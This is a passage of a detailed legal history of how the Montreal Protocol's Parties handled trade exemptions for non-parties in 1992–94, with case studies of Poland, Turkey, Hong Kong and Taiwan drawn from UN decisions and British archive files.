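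Many Parties failed to report their own data. At the August meeting the Committee noted that only 55 of the 100 Parties expected to report had met their obligations. Twelve that had joined before the end of 1991, including Italy, Belarus and Ukraine, had never sent any data. The Committee invited those twelve to explain themselves in Bangkok, and nobody proposed to stop selling them CFCs. A non-party such as Gabon or Laos needed complete figures to keep buying. Countries were therefore treated differently because of their membership as well as their conduct, which was also the weakness in the 1987 argument that the trade bans would distinguish between countries only by their conduct.

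Some non-Parties found it simpler to join the Protocol. Of the 25 that had attended the Copenhagen meeting, at least eight attended the Bangkok meeting a year later as Parties: the Bahamas, Kuwait, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Swaziland, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. None of these eight had applied under the scheme. Developing countries that joined also gained the ten-year delay and access to funding.

The scheme did little about the Russian complaint either. Lithuania was the only former Soviet republic to apply.

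### The Fifth Meeting ends the scheme for full non-parties

The Parties adopted the promised final decision, UNEP's *Decision V/3*, in Bangkok in November 1993. They noted the information that non-Parties had sent and asked the Secretariat to tell those states that the trade restrictions applied to all non-Parties. They did not assess the applicants one by one, and Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar and Viet Nam got no determination even though they had satisfied the Committee. Any of the four still outside the Protocol was again subject to the export bans. Colombia kept its exemption because a separate decision, with its own end date, covered it.

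The Parties extended the exemption until the Sixth Meeting for four late ratifiers, Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had asked for more time to complete their ratification of the London Amendment. In return, each had to prove by 31 March 1994 that it had been in full compliance during 1993. The other six late ratifiers whose data the Committee had accepted got no extension, and there is no record that any asked for one.

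Malta's data had been incomplete in August. The Committee met again in Bangkok, but UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993) on that meeting covers only Parties that had failed to report and does not mention data from non-Parties. The Parties nevertheless accepted that Malta had shown compliance for 1992. The Committee's review was supposed to inform the final decision, but any review of Malta's data must have been informal, if it happened at all.

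Decision V/3 also indicates that the compliance test extended beyond the substances a country wanted to buy, contrary to what Victor's description implies. The four countries were all Parties to the 1987 treaty, so they faced export bans only on Annex B substances. But the Parties asked them for proof of compliance with Articles 2, 2A to 2E and 4, which also cover CFCs and halons. A country could therefore lose access to methyl chloroform by using too much CFC-12.

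In the last paragraph, the Parties agreed to the extension "on the understanding" that they would grant future exemptions only in accordance with Article 4(8). They may have felt that the provisional scheme had departed from the clause, or may only have wanted to discourage more requests. The drafting is careless. It exempts the four from "the trade controls in Articles 2, 2A to 2E and 4", although the bans are all in Article 4, and it does not make clear whether the four could now sell to Parties as well as buy from them. The Parties described it as an extension of the 1992 scheme, so it probably covered only purchases.

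### Poland and Turkey in 1994

UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1994) records the World Bank's representative as saying that Turkey was one of only five countries that had reported data for 1993 by July 1994. Only half the Parties had reported even for 1992. The representative credited the institutions Turkey had set up to handle data. But Turkey also stood to lose its exemption if it missed the March deadline, whereas a Party in good standing had until September and risked little if it was late.

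Malta and Jordan had ratified the London Amendment by October 1994, which left Poland and Turkey. When the Committee met that month to discuss a draft decision, Poland and Turkey submitted a handwritten statement asking for clearer wording about their status. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1994) shows that Poland's representative, whom the Committee had invited, asked for another explicit exemption on the same terms as before, with the dates moved a year later.

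In UNEP's *Decision VI/4*, the Parties noted that both countries had shown compliance for 1993 and asked for new data by 31 March 1995 to establish their "continued eligibility" under Article 4(8) for 1995–96. They also welcomed both countries' plans to ratify in 1995. The decision never expressly grants an exemption, but the word "continued" implies one. The Parties described it as "treatment as Parties", which is more generous than the wording of Article 4(8).

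Both exemptions relied on data for the previous year, but in October 1994 that meant 1993, when the limits were much easier to meet. On 1 January 1994 the limit on the first CFCs had fallen from the 1986 level to a quarter of it, and developed countries had to stop consuming halons except for any agreed essential uses.

Poland's representative raised this problem at the same Committee meeting. Poland imported its CFCs, and he had heard that many manufacturers would stop production in 1995. He asked to combine the limits for 1994 and 1995. A country that had consumed 1,000 ODP tonnes in 1986 could consume 250 tonnes in each of those years. Poland's proposal would have let it buy while CFCs were still on sale, up to a total of 500 tonnes at any time in the two years.

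A Secretariat official said that Poland was not bound by the new limit because it had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. That seems to have been a mistake, since the Copenhagen meeting had adopted the faster CFC schedule as an adjustment, which needs no ratification. The Committee's president, Hugo Schally of Austria, answered that Poland would still have to show that it met the limit to qualify under Article 4(8). The Committee refused to go beyond the treaty's text.

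Schally also suggested that Poland, once it had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, could explain its difficulties under the non-compliance procedure. A Party that missed a limit could negotiate, whereas a country relying on Article 4(8) that did so would no longer qualify for its exemption. In 1995 Poland joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Russia and Ukraine in warning the Parties that they might not be able to comply. Victor found that the Committee responded by looking for ways to help, and by the end of that year it considered only Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to be out of compliance.

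### From outsiders to late ratifiers

Article 4(8) does not require a state to intend to join the Protocol, but each time the Parties exempted a country by name in these years, they linked the exemption to its ratification. Colombia's exemption was to end when the treaty took effect for it, the 1993 extension was for countries "pending completion" of their procedures, and in 1994 the Parties welcomed the last two countries' plans to ratify. The Parties thus used a clause that allowed permanent trade with non-parties to give joining countries a grace period.

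This does not prove that the Parties would have refused a compliant state that meant to stay out. Viet Nam and Myanmar had passed the review and had representatives in Bangkok, but Decision V/3 records no request for an extension from either. No government is known to have told the Parties that it would keep the limits permanently and never join.

The late ratifiers also had advantages unrelated to their data. They were Parties, and the Meeting decided by consensus, so they took part in deciding their own cases. A Polish official had been a vice-president of the Copenhagen meeting that created the scheme. In Bangkok, the Parties extended the exemption for Jordan and Poland, elected Jordan to the Implementation Committee, and gave Poland a seat on the body that runs the treaty's fund. In October 1994 Poland's representative could argue over the wording in person. The twelve full non-parties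 had no representatives present when the Committee reviewed their figures.

Colombia is the only full non-party that a Meeting has exempted by name. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists no decisions between the 1994 decision and 2003, and the later titles name countries only because of the Beijing Amendment. Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar and Viet Nam came closest to an exemption, with about eight months of provisional access to exports and a favourable line in a committee report.

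## Hong Kong in 1993 and the data needed to prove compliance

Hong Kong was one of the late ratifiers whose data the Implementation Committee accepted in August 1993 without publishing the figures. But Britain governed Hong Kong until 1997 and applied on its behalf, and its correspondence about the case is in file FCO 40/4055 at the UK National Archives. The letters show what officials thought a government had to send to prove "full compliance", and that they could check little of it.

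### Why Hong Kong needed the exemption

Britain's ratification of the original Protocol in December 1988 covered Hong Kong, but its ratification of the London Amendment three years later did not. According to the Executive Council's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a briefing note for the governor's cabinet, Hong Kong first had to amend its Ozone Layer Protection Ordinance and make new regulations.

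Britain also had to consult China, which would inherit the obligation in 1997. In October 1992 Britain proposed extending the amendment to Hong Kong from January 1993, but China gave no substantive answer until June 1993. China is unlikely to have objected to the amendment itself, since it had joined it in 1991.

Until the extension took effect, Hong Kong counted as a non-Party for methyl chloroform and the other Annex B substances. Parties would have to stop selling it these substances from 10 August 1993. Hong Kong produced no ozone-depleting substances, so it would have had to use its stocks or buy from other non-Parties.

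The provisional scheme agreed at Copenhagen offered a way around the ban. Hong Kong would have filed nothing if it had followed Nolan and Godfrey's advice, but it had sent London its figures by mid-February, well before the 31 March deadline.

The scheme was for any "State not party". Hong Kong was not a state, but the officials did not treat this as an obstacle. Britain was a Party and was responsible for Hong Kong internationally. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office expected each British territory to meet the limits individually, so Hong Kong could not rely on cuts in Britain's own consumption.

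### The officials' checklist

The Parties had asked for data "as specified in Article 7" but had not listed the figures they wanted. The Department of the Environment worked out a list from the treaty, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office sent it to Hong Kong on 3 March 1993 as an annex to a letter. The table compares that list with the data London already had.

| Substances | Period | What the figures had to show | What London had |
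|---|---|---|---|
| First five CFCs | 1986 | baseline | complete |
| | July 1989 to June 1990 | production and consumption no higher than in 1986 | complete, in ODP tonnes |
| | July 1990 to June 1991 | the same | complete, in ODP tonnes |
| | July 1991 to December 1992 | no more than 150% of 1986 | last six months missing |
| | since 1 January 1990 | no imports from non-Parties | nothing |
| Halons | 1986 | baseline | complete |
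| | 1992 | production and consumption no higher than in 1986 | last six months missing |
| | since 1 January 1990 | no imports from non-Parties | nothing |
| Annex B substances and HCFCs | 1989 | baseline only | complete, in mixed units |

The periods are odd because the Parties changed the control year. The first limit on CFCs began in July 1989, six months after the Protocol entered into force, so the early control years ran from July to June. The Parties moved to calendar years from 1993, which left an 18-month period in between. The 150% limit for that period was still a freeze, because 18 months is one and a half years.

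Annual calendar-year returns would not have matched these periods. Hong Kong could provide data for most of them only because Britain required its territories to report every six months. A telegram to the territories in the name of the Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, repeated this requirement.

The limits on Annex B substances had begun only in January 1993, and HCFCs had no limits yet, so the officials wanted just a 1989 baseline for each group. Hong Kong therefore had the least to prove about the gases it was trying to keep buying.

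The officials also wanted exports divided between Parties and non-Parties. This division could not have changed the result for the periods on the list, because until the end of 1992 Hong Kong could lawfully export to non-Parties and subtract those exports from its consumption. But it would have shown how much trade Hong Kong had to stop in 1993.

The lack of figures for July to December 1992 was more serious. The department reasoned that they were "not, strictly speaking, due", because Article 7 gives Parties nine months to report, but that sending them would look good. That reading was generous, since a government could have met the reporting deadline without showing that it had kept to the most recent limits.

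### A worked example

The file does not contain Hong Kong's figures, so the ones below are invented. They describe a territory that imports three CFCs, re-exports some and makes none, so its consumption is imports minus exports.

| Gas (ozone-depleting potential) | 1986, tonnes | 1986, ODP tonnes | July 1989 to June 1990, tonnes | July 1989 to June 1990, ODP tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 (1.0) | 500 − 100 = 400 | 400 | 450 − 100 = 350 | 350 |
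| CFC-12 (1.0) | 700 − 200 = 500 | 500 | 660 − 200 = 460 | 460 |
| CFC-113 (0.8) | 1,000 − 0 = 1,000 | 800 | 1,100 − 0 = 1,100 | 880 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,910 | 1,690 |

The freeze applies to the total in ODP tonnes. The territory's consumption of 1,690 is below its 1986 level of 1,700, so it passes, even though the weight of gas it consumed rose by ten tonnes.

Hong Kong's returns gave half-yearly figures in ODP tonnes and at least some other CFC and halon figures in metric tonnes. If the invented territory had consumed 1,800 ODP tonnes in 1989–90, an official who compared that with the unconverted baseline of 1,900 metric tonnes would have judged the territory compliant, although it was 100 ODP tonnes over the limit. The error could be much larger for halons, because one metric tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten ODP tonnes.

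The Secretariat avoided this problem by doing the conversion itself. On its 1993 forms, as UNEP set them out, it asked for unweighted metric tonnes of each gas. Separate figures are also easier to check against an importer's invoices, because a total of 80 ODP tonnes could be 80 tonnes of CFC-12 or 100 tonnes of CFC-113.

For the 18-month period, the territory's limit is 1.5 × 1,700 = 2,550 ODP tonnes. If it consumed 840 tonnes in the second half of 1991 and 830 in the first half of 1992, it would have 880 left for the rest of 1992, enough to stay within the limit at its usual rate. But the formula counts gas when it is imported, whether or not anyone uses it. In November 1992 the Parties brought forward the end of CFC production, and importers who stocked up that winter could have pushed the territory over the limit.

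Officials in London were in a similar position in early March. After what the department called "some intricate mathematics", they found that Hong Kong had "probably" complied with the CFC freeze in the two years to June 1991. They could not yet have concluded even that about the following 18 months, or about halons in 1992.

### What rested on Hong Kong's word

A calculation like this can prove that a territory kept to the limit, but only if the figures are correct, and the applicant supplies all of them, including the baseline. Suppose the invented territory had also re-exported 100 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 and kept no record of it. Its true baseline would be 1,620 ODP tonnes, so its 1,690 in 1989–90 would be a breach, which the missing record would hide. Hong Kong's ordinance dates from 1989, so its 1986 figures must have come from a source other than the licences issued under it.

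The Secretariat could not easily have caught such an error. The text of Article 7 that UNEP reproduced in 1991 required exporters to report only their total sales to Parties and their total sales to non-Parties, so nobody could have identified Hong Kong's purchases from those reports. To check them, the Secretariat would have had to ask exporting countries for their sales by destination.

Hong Kong's claim to have no production was easier to believe, partly because a CFC plant is hard to hide in a small territory. Philomena Ho (1990), in *Ozone Layer Protection Ordinance 1989*, had also told London that Hong Kong made none of the substances then controlled, so it could ban their manufacture and limit consumption with import quotas.

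Consumption figures cannot show where imports came from. If 60 of the invented territory's 660 tonnes of CFC-12 had come from a non-Party, its consumption would still be 1,690 ODP tonnes, which meets the freeze. But the territory would have broken Article 4, so it would not be in full compliance. This mattered in Hong Kong, where the deputy political adviser had already asked London whether China's ratification covered Taiwan (Bradley, 1991, *Hong Kong and the Montreal Protocol*).

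On 3 March the Foreign and Commonwealth Office therefore asked Hong Kong to show that it had imported no CFCs or halons from non-Parties since January 1990. Hong Kong sent more data on 8 March. Two days later the Office asked Godfrey to confirm that she could now submit the data to the Secretariat.

Five days is little time to work through three years of import records, unless the import licences already gave the country of origin. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office did not know whether they did. On 5 August, while reviewing Hong Kong's legislation for a different purpose, the extension of the London Amendment, it could say only that it was "possible" that licence applications included the country. Its lawyers had also found nothing in the legislation about collecting data.

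Hong Kong sent copies of its licence forms a week later, and by October the Foreign and Commonwealth Office thought the licence system seemed adequate for import and export data. The Office still could not tell how Hong Kong would count any gas used as a raw material for other chemicals, an amount Article 7 requires governments to report. By then the Implementation Committee had accepted Hong Kong's data.

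Even under a good licence system, CFCs made in a non-Party could pass through a Party's port and look legitimate, because an importer might name the country that shipped the gas instead of the one that made it.

The officials tried to support the figures with copies of Hong Kong's laws, which the 1992 scheme did not require. In the March letter they also asked whether the amended ordinance banned exports to non-Parties (they wrote "from", evidently a slip). According to the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.8)* (2026), a notification of Hong Kong's trade restrictions, the ban on trade with non-Parties dates from 1 July 1989, early enough to cover the whole period in question. Such a law makes the claim more believable, since an importer would have had to break it for the claim to be false, but it does not show what crossed the border.

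The department's checklist also left out the duty in Article 4 to discourage exports of technology for making or using the gases, although the scheme required compliance with the whole article. It covered only what a government could show with trade figures. When the lawyers raised the technology duty in August, they found nothing about it in Hong Kong's legislation. In October they decided that administrative measures would be enough.

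### How the application ended

Britain submitted the data, and the Committee accepted it on 26 August 1993. The ban on Annex B substances had begun sixteen days earlier, but the provisional exemption already covered Hong Kong's purchases.

Meanwhile, Hong Kong was completing the steps to come under the London Amendment. On 1 July it told the Foreign and Commonwealth Office that its legislation was finished and that China had agreed. On 11 August, the day after the ban began, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office was still waiting for answers about the legislation. On 24 August the lawyers allowed the extension of the amendment to Hong Kong to go ahead, although they had not fully considered Hong Kong's answers. A week later Hogwood, the official handling the case, reported in *Montreal Protocol* (1993) that she had begun arranging it.

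The amendment probably took effect for Hong Kong on 8 September 1993, the date given in the Dutch government's treaty database. That date is shortly after Hogwood's letter, and the database gives the same date for Guernsey, which Hogwood had included in the same arrangements. Two other records are hard to reconcile with that date. A British speaking note marked 8 October, *The 1992 Copenhagen Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), still describes the extension as "in progress", though it may have repeated older wording. UNEP's *Ratification declaration notes* omit Hong Kong from the territories to which Britain extended the amendment.

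If so, Hong Kong needed the exemption for about four weeks. Without the exemption, Parties would have had to stop selling Annex B substances to Hong Kong on 10 August, even though it had the required laws and China's consent. By the time the Parties met in Bangkok in November, Hong Kong had no reason to ask for an extension.

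## Taiwan, which could not be certified as a state

Taiwan made and traded ozone-depleting gases, but it could not join the Protocol. Only states and regional organisations can join, and neither the United Nations nor most governments recognise Taiwan as a state. It could not use Article 4(8) either, because the Meeting of the Parties would first have had to call it a "State not party to this Protocol". Britain could apply on Hong Kong's behalf because it was responsible for the territory internationally, but no Party could do this for Taiwan. An AI compute agreement with the same wording would exclude Taiwan in the same way, though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

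The trade bans use the same phrase, so their effect on Taiwan depended on how a Party classified it.

| Classification of Taiwan | Does the ban apply? | Could the Meeting lift it under Article 4(8)? |
|---|---|---|
| A state outside the Protocol | yes | yes, if Taiwan complied |
| Not a state, and so not a "State not party" | no | there is no ban to lift |
| Not a state, but still a non-Party | yes | no |
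| Part of China, and so covered by China's membership | no | there is no ban to lift |

The first classification would have let Taiwan apply like any other non-party, but China would have objected, and few governments could have voted for it without contradicting their own policy. The last classification would have made China responsible for factories it did not control. China did use that method for Hong Kong, but it was about to take over the government there. In a declaration published by UNEP, China applied the Protocol to Hong Kong from July 1997 and gave up the delay allowed to developing countries for that territory.

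British officials concentrated on the two middle classifications. Their letters are in the file with the Hong Kong application and in another on Hong Kong's relations with Taiwan. The letters show what the British government thought, but describe the Chinese and Taiwanese positions only second-hand.

### Two routes at Copenhagen

Taiwan had no seat at the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992 and is not among the 25 non-party states that UNEP listed as attending. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-backed research body, appears under "other organizations", along with Greenpeace and Toshiba.

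In a letter to Brussels on 18 February 1993, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office described two solutions that British officials had discussed at the meeting with European Community partners and other important Parties.

One was a formal decision under Article 11(4)(j), which lets the Meeting take any additional action needed to achieve the Protocol's purposes. That paragraph does not mention states, so the Parties could probably have set Taiwan the same conditions as Article 4(8) without deciding Taiwan's status. The other was an understanding on how to interpret Article 4, reached outside the formal meeting. This would have avoided a vote, but a Party that later changed its mind could have ignored it.

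Both solutions aimed for Taiwan to comply and the Parties to lift the trade restrictions without Britain having to recognise Taiwan as a state.

Taiwan then raised the issue in a public statement at Copenhagen. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office thought that, for the foreseeable future, this had ended any chance of persuading all the Parties, including China. The letter does not quote the statement or explain why it did so much damage. The likely reason is that China might have tolerated a quiet arrangement but could not openly accept one that Taiwan was publicising. Taiwan had some reason to be impatient, since the ban on exporting the first CFCs and halons to non-Parties was due to start five weeks later.

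### Why nobody wanted to outvote China

The Parties did not need China's consent. In a minute of 12 January 1993, Hogwood noted that the rules of procedure allowed them to decide by a two-thirds majority. They could do so at the next annual meeting in the autumn. Any Party could also ask for an extraordinary meeting if a third of the Parties supported the request within six months.

She did not expect anyone to try. The Department of the Environment called China's participation "the jewel in the crown", and she thought the Parties would avoid anything that might lead China to withdraw. Several European Community governments had told her that any solution must be acceptable to China.

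China mattered a great deal to the ozone layer. The chairman of the committee that ran the Protocol's fund told the Copenhagen meeting that the committee had approved nine national phase-out programmes. Once it also approved China's, he said, the programmes would cover more than half of developing-country Parties' consumption of controlled substances. If the choice really was between certifying Taiwan and keeping China in the Protocol, keeping China was better for the ozone layer.

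It is less clear that this was the choice. Hogwood described a risk that China would withdraw, but did not report a threat to do so. China also had strong reasons to stay, because leaving would have ended its access to the fund and made it subject to the trade bans. The officials' motives were not purely environmental either. Hogwood's impression from Copenhagen was that trade and political interests outweighed the environmental arguments for a formal decision.

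### The State Department's reading

Hogwood concluded that most Parties would adopt the American interpretation, which the British embassy in Washington had reported in April 1992. Under this interpretation, Article 4 does not restrict trade with Taiwan, because it covers trade with any "State not party" and Taiwan is not a state. Britain had already told Hong Kong that the Protocol did not rule out its CFC trade with Taiwan. *Points to make*, an undated speaking note from Britain's Environment, Science and Energy Department, states that Japan took the same view as the United States.

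American regulations also treated Taiwan as a special case. The US Environmental Protection Agency's ozone rule of December 1993 lists only Colombia under "Nations Complying With, but not Parties to, the Protocol" (EPA 1993). For Taiwan, a footnote refers readers to a separate discussion of trade restrictions.

Jill Barrett, an assistant legal adviser at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, thought the reading was legitimate but "rather literal" and not fully consistent with the Protocol's environmental objectives. She also pointed out that Britain could not adopt it for Hong Kong's trade alone, because if Article 4 did not apply to Taiwan, it did not apply to any of Taiwan's trade.

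This would have given Taiwan more than a determination under Article 4(8) gives a state, because Taiwan would not have had to meet any of the clause's conditions. For example, it could have bought CFCs from Parties and resold them to states with no limits.

The officials do not seem to have discussed how Article 3 limits the effect of the literal reading. Its rule on counting exports refers to "non-Parties", not "States", so read just as literally, it covers Taiwan. From 1993, a Party would therefore have had to count any CFCs it sold to Taiwan as its own consumption, even though Article 4 did not forbid the sale. As the limits on developed countries tightened, those countries would have had less and less to sell to Taiwan.

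### What Britain expected to lose

In the February letter, Hogwood said frankly that Britain wanted to keep up the CFC trade between Hong Kong and Taiwan and to protect British-owned production facilities in Taiwan. She called the State Department's reading the only way to do both.

She also identified its environmental drawback, which was that Britain would lose its leverage over Taiwan. Britain could tell Taiwan that it expected compliance but would find this hard to enforce. As a partial remedy, the speaking note proposed telling Taiwan informally that the interpretation depended on its "good behaviour". Officials realised that they could not make such a condition public. The condition would also have been legally awkward, because if Article 4 did not apply to Taiwan at all, bad behaviour by Taiwan could not make it apply.

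Any later restriction would have needed some other legal basis. The Department of Trade and Industry thought it had found one.

### The trade department's argument

Ian Fletcher, an official in that department, wrote to Hogwood on 14 January. He favoured the State Department's reading because it would let British trade continue and still allow Britain to press Taiwan over its CFC policies. He thought a ban might harm British companies without doing much for the environment.

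Fletcher's main concern was GATT, which Taiwan was applying to join as a separate customs territory. As a member, it could expect the same treatment as other members. Fletcher thought that if Britain treated Taiwan as a non-Party and banned the trade even though Taiwan was following the Protocol's rules, the ban would be "gratuitous (and thus probably GATT-illegal)". The 1987 trade sub-group had made a similar argument for exempting non-Parties that complied, but Fletcher applied it to a territory that the exemption could not cover.

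Hogwood asked him what Britain could do if Taiwan did not comply. His reply of 4 February can be set out in five steps:

1. The State Department's reading frees Taiwan from the Protocol's trade bans, but it gives Taiwan no right under the Protocol to trade.
2. If Parties restricted their CFC trade with Taiwan after it joined GATT, it could complain of discrimination, and they would need one of the exceptions in GATT's Article XX.
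3. Article XX(b), on protecting health, would cover the restriction because ozone loss is dangerous.
4. Article XX forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. A government's policy on CFCs is one of those conditions.
5. Parties could therefore restrict trade with Taiwan if its policy fell short, just as they restricted trade with other outsiders.

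Fletcher went further and argued that if the Parties banned trade with a GATT member that had weak CFC controls, fairness would require them to ban trade with Taiwan too if its controls were equally weak.

This argument is strong whether or not Taiwan joined GATT, because any GATT member under the ban could have complained under Article I that Taiwan's CFCs were still allowed in.

In practice, though, a government would have had to bring a case, and few outside the Protocol were likely to do so over a gas that most governments were phasing out. Fletcher also accepted that the Protocol would not provide for such a restriction. Each government would therefore have been acting alone, judging Taiwan's policy without the Implementation Committee or a decision by the Meeting. That kind of unilateral judgement later counted against the United States in the WTO shrimp case.

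Hogwood does not seem to have relied on the argument. Two weeks after Fletcher's second letter, she still told Brussels that the reading would remove Britain's leverage.

### One missing word in European law

The European Community had put Article 4 into its own law in Regulation 594/91. Its English text controlled trade with "non-Parties", without the word "State". The European Commission regarded Taiwan as a non-Party, although it was willing to consider other interpretations. If its view prevailed, British companies that traded CFCs with Taiwan would be breaking Community law even if the Protocol allowed the trade.

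Barrett suggested putting three arguments to the Commission. The first was that the literal reading of the Protocol was correct. The second was that the Community had meant the regulation to give effect to the Protocol, so both should have the same meaning, and the French versions did not differ on this point. The third was that the Commission's view might lead to an "unliftable ban", because the regulation would forbid trade with Taiwan as a non-Party, but the Parties could exempt only a state.

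Her last argument is that a ban Taiwan could not end by complying would have been the worst outcome for both trade and the ozone layer. The prospect of ending a ban gives a government a reason to comply. Without that prospect, Taiwan would have gained nothing from complying, at least in this trade.

The simplest solution was to change the regulation, which the Commission was already redrafting. On 22 January Hogwood understood that the new text would say "any State not Party". A week later the Department of the Environment told Hogwood that it only hoped for this wording. Its staff had tried at least a dozen times to reach the Commission's environment department without getting through. They also found that few people in other governments understood the problem that the missing word caused.

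Hugh Davies, of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's Far Eastern Department, replied to Hogwood's minute that the European partners had agreed only a "minimalist" common position on Taiwan. He wanted the wording changed to bring Britain closer to the American position "and save a lot of angst". Hogwood preferred the Commission to propose the change, so that Britain would not have to introduce it during the negotiations.

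The Commission's draft had arrived by June. As Barrett explained to Hogwood, it now used "any State not party" in the four articles that restricted trade. But it still used "non-Party" in the next article, the Community's version of Article 4(8). Read literally, the draft would have left Taiwan outside the bans while making it eligible for an exemption from them. Barrett recommended using "State" there too, and Hogwood asked colleagues to take the remaining inconsistencies up with the Commission.

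The British wording did not settle the matter, and by 2000 the Community's ozone regulation, Regulation 2037/2000, had a separate article on territories that the Protocol does not cover. The trade bans apply to such a territory as they do to a state outside the Protocol, but the Commission can lift them if the territory's authorities fully comply with the Protocol and have submitted the data that its Article 7 requires.

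This is nearly the same test as Article 4(8), with two changes that avoid the dispute over recognition. The applicant is a territory with authorities, so nobody has to call it a state, and the Commission, rather than the Meeting, makes the decision, so China has no say. Europe could therefore keep its leverage over a place like Taiwan and still offer it a way out of the ban. But a decision by the Commission opens only the European market.

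The New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Act 1993* (1993) banned bulk exports of the gases to certain countries outside the Protocol after 1 April 1993. The act refers to a "country", which covers Taiwan more naturally than "State" does. The New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000* (2000) define a "complying country" as one that has received a determination in accordance with the Protocol, and they make a certificate from the foreign minister conclusive evidence of whether a country has that status. If Taiwan counted as a country but could not get a determination, and the minister was unwilling to issue a certificate anyway, New Zealand's law came close to the ban Barrett had warned about, which could not be lifted.

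### Taiwan's controls on itself

Taiwan had started to follow the Protocol before any of these letters. *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024), a case study based on Taiwanese government records, dates the first step to 1989, when several ministries formed a working group on the treaty. The economics ministry issued rules on the controlled chemicals in 1993. According to the case study, Taiwan's consumption has been zero since 1994 for halons and since 1996 for CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Those are the Protocol's dates for developed countries, without the ten extra years that developing-country Parties had.

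Taiwan's rules for HCFCs follow the treaty even more closely. The Environmental Protection Administration's *HCFCs Consumption Management Regulations* (2003) use the Protocol's formula for consumption. As later revised, the regulations set a baseline of 638.156 ODP tonnes and limit consumption to 65% of it from 2004, 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, 0.5% from 2020 and zero from 2030. These percentages and dates also match the Protocol's schedule for developed countries.

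Companies in Taiwan need a permit to import HCFCs, and those with quotas must report every quarter on what they bought, used, sold and stored. The regulator holds back a tenth of each year's limit for defence, emergencies and national development. A supplier that transfers its quota without permission can lose twice the transferred amount the following year. Taiwan built this licensing system even though Article 4(8) does not require non-parties to have one.

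Taiwan also has its own version of the trade bans. It allows imports and exports of HCFCs only with "states or regions" that comply with the Protocol and its amendments and that the agency has approved and announced. The word "regions" lets the agency approve a trading partner without deciding whether it is a state, which avoids the problem Taiwan itself had with Article 4. Taiwan's methyl bromide rules, issued in 2004, limit imports similarly.

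Taiwan joined the WTO in 2002 and later had to justify to the organisation its ban on importing ozone-depleting substances. Taiwan, which the WTO calls Chinese Taipei, relied on Article XX(b), the health exception that Fletcher had discussed, in its notification (WTO, *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)*, 2020). It left the space for commitments outside the WTO blank, presumably because it has no obligations under the Protocol to list.

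Taiwanese officials still follow the Parties' decisions in person. Two from the environment agency and one from the foreign ministry went to Quito for the 2018 Meeting of the Parties, according to the official report on the trip, *出席「蒙特婁議定書第三十次締約國會議」報告* (謝, 謝 and 朱, 2018).

The British fear of losing leverage seems exaggerated, because Taiwan adopted most of these rules even though the United States and Japan thought the trade bans did not apply to it. Trade pressure may still have mattered, because in 1993 Taiwan could not be sure of its access to the European market, was trying to join GATT, and depended on governments that could change their interpretation at any time. The available evidence is not enough to separate these reasons from a wish to protect the ozone layer or to look like a responsible member of the international community.

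### Would Taiwan have passed?

Taiwan would have found it hard to meet the Article 4(8) test in early 1993. Like Hong Kong, it would have needed figures going back to 1986, but its first rules on the controlled chemicals date from 1993, four years after Hong Kong's ordinance. It would have needed another source for the earlier years.

By the late 1990s Taiwan had a much stronger case. If the reported figures are right, it had met the developed-country deadlines for CFCs and halons, which some Parties had failed to do. The HCFC regulations later provided most of the remaining evidence, including quarterly company reports from which the agency could compile annual totals.

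The Implementation Committee would still have had questions. The 2024 case study states at one point that Taiwan produced no HCFCs and at another that its only manufacturer was still making them in 2005, when it produced 80 ODP tonnes of HCFC-22. It also reports that Taiwan based its HCFC baseline on 1996 consumption, whereas the Protocol's baseline year is 1989. If that is correct, Taiwan applied the right percentages to a different starting figure, so meeting its own limit would not prove that it had met the Protocol's. A determination also depends on whether companies followed the regulations, and the case study lists the yearly limits but gives few figures for what Taiwan actually consumed.

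HFCs could be a bigger obstacle. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the government had drafted HFC rules to align Taiwan with the Kigali Amendment. The environment ministry announced the final rules on 25 February 2025. According to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025), the rules banned the production of 18 HFCs immediately and required approval for imports and exports from July 2025. They limit annual consumption to about 24.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from 2026, with reductions to follow. ChemRadar's *Taiwan, China to Fully Regulate 18 Hydrofluorocarbons Starting 2025* reports that companies may trade HFCs only with countries or regions that comply with the Protocol.

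The production ban is stricter than the Kigali Amendment, which only requires gradual cuts. The ban probably had little effect on Taiwan, because its HFC output had been a by-product of making HCFC-22, and Taiwan had stopped making HCFC-22 by 2006. The limits on consumption are much looser. The table compares them with the amendment's two main schedules, each as a percentage of its own baseline.

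| From | Taiwan | Kigali, most developing countries | Kigali, most developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 2029 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 2045 | 20% | 20% | 15% |

Taiwan met the developed-country dates for CFCs and halons but has chosen the developing-country schedule for HFCs. Kigali's trade bans will begin in 2033 at the earliest, when Taiwan will still allow itself 90% of its baseline and most developed-country Parties will be down to 30%. Even if the Parties found a way to consider Taiwan's case without calling it a state, it would fail on HFCs if they tested it against the developed-country schedule, as they did Colombia.

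## The dispute over HCFC trade, 2003 to 2005

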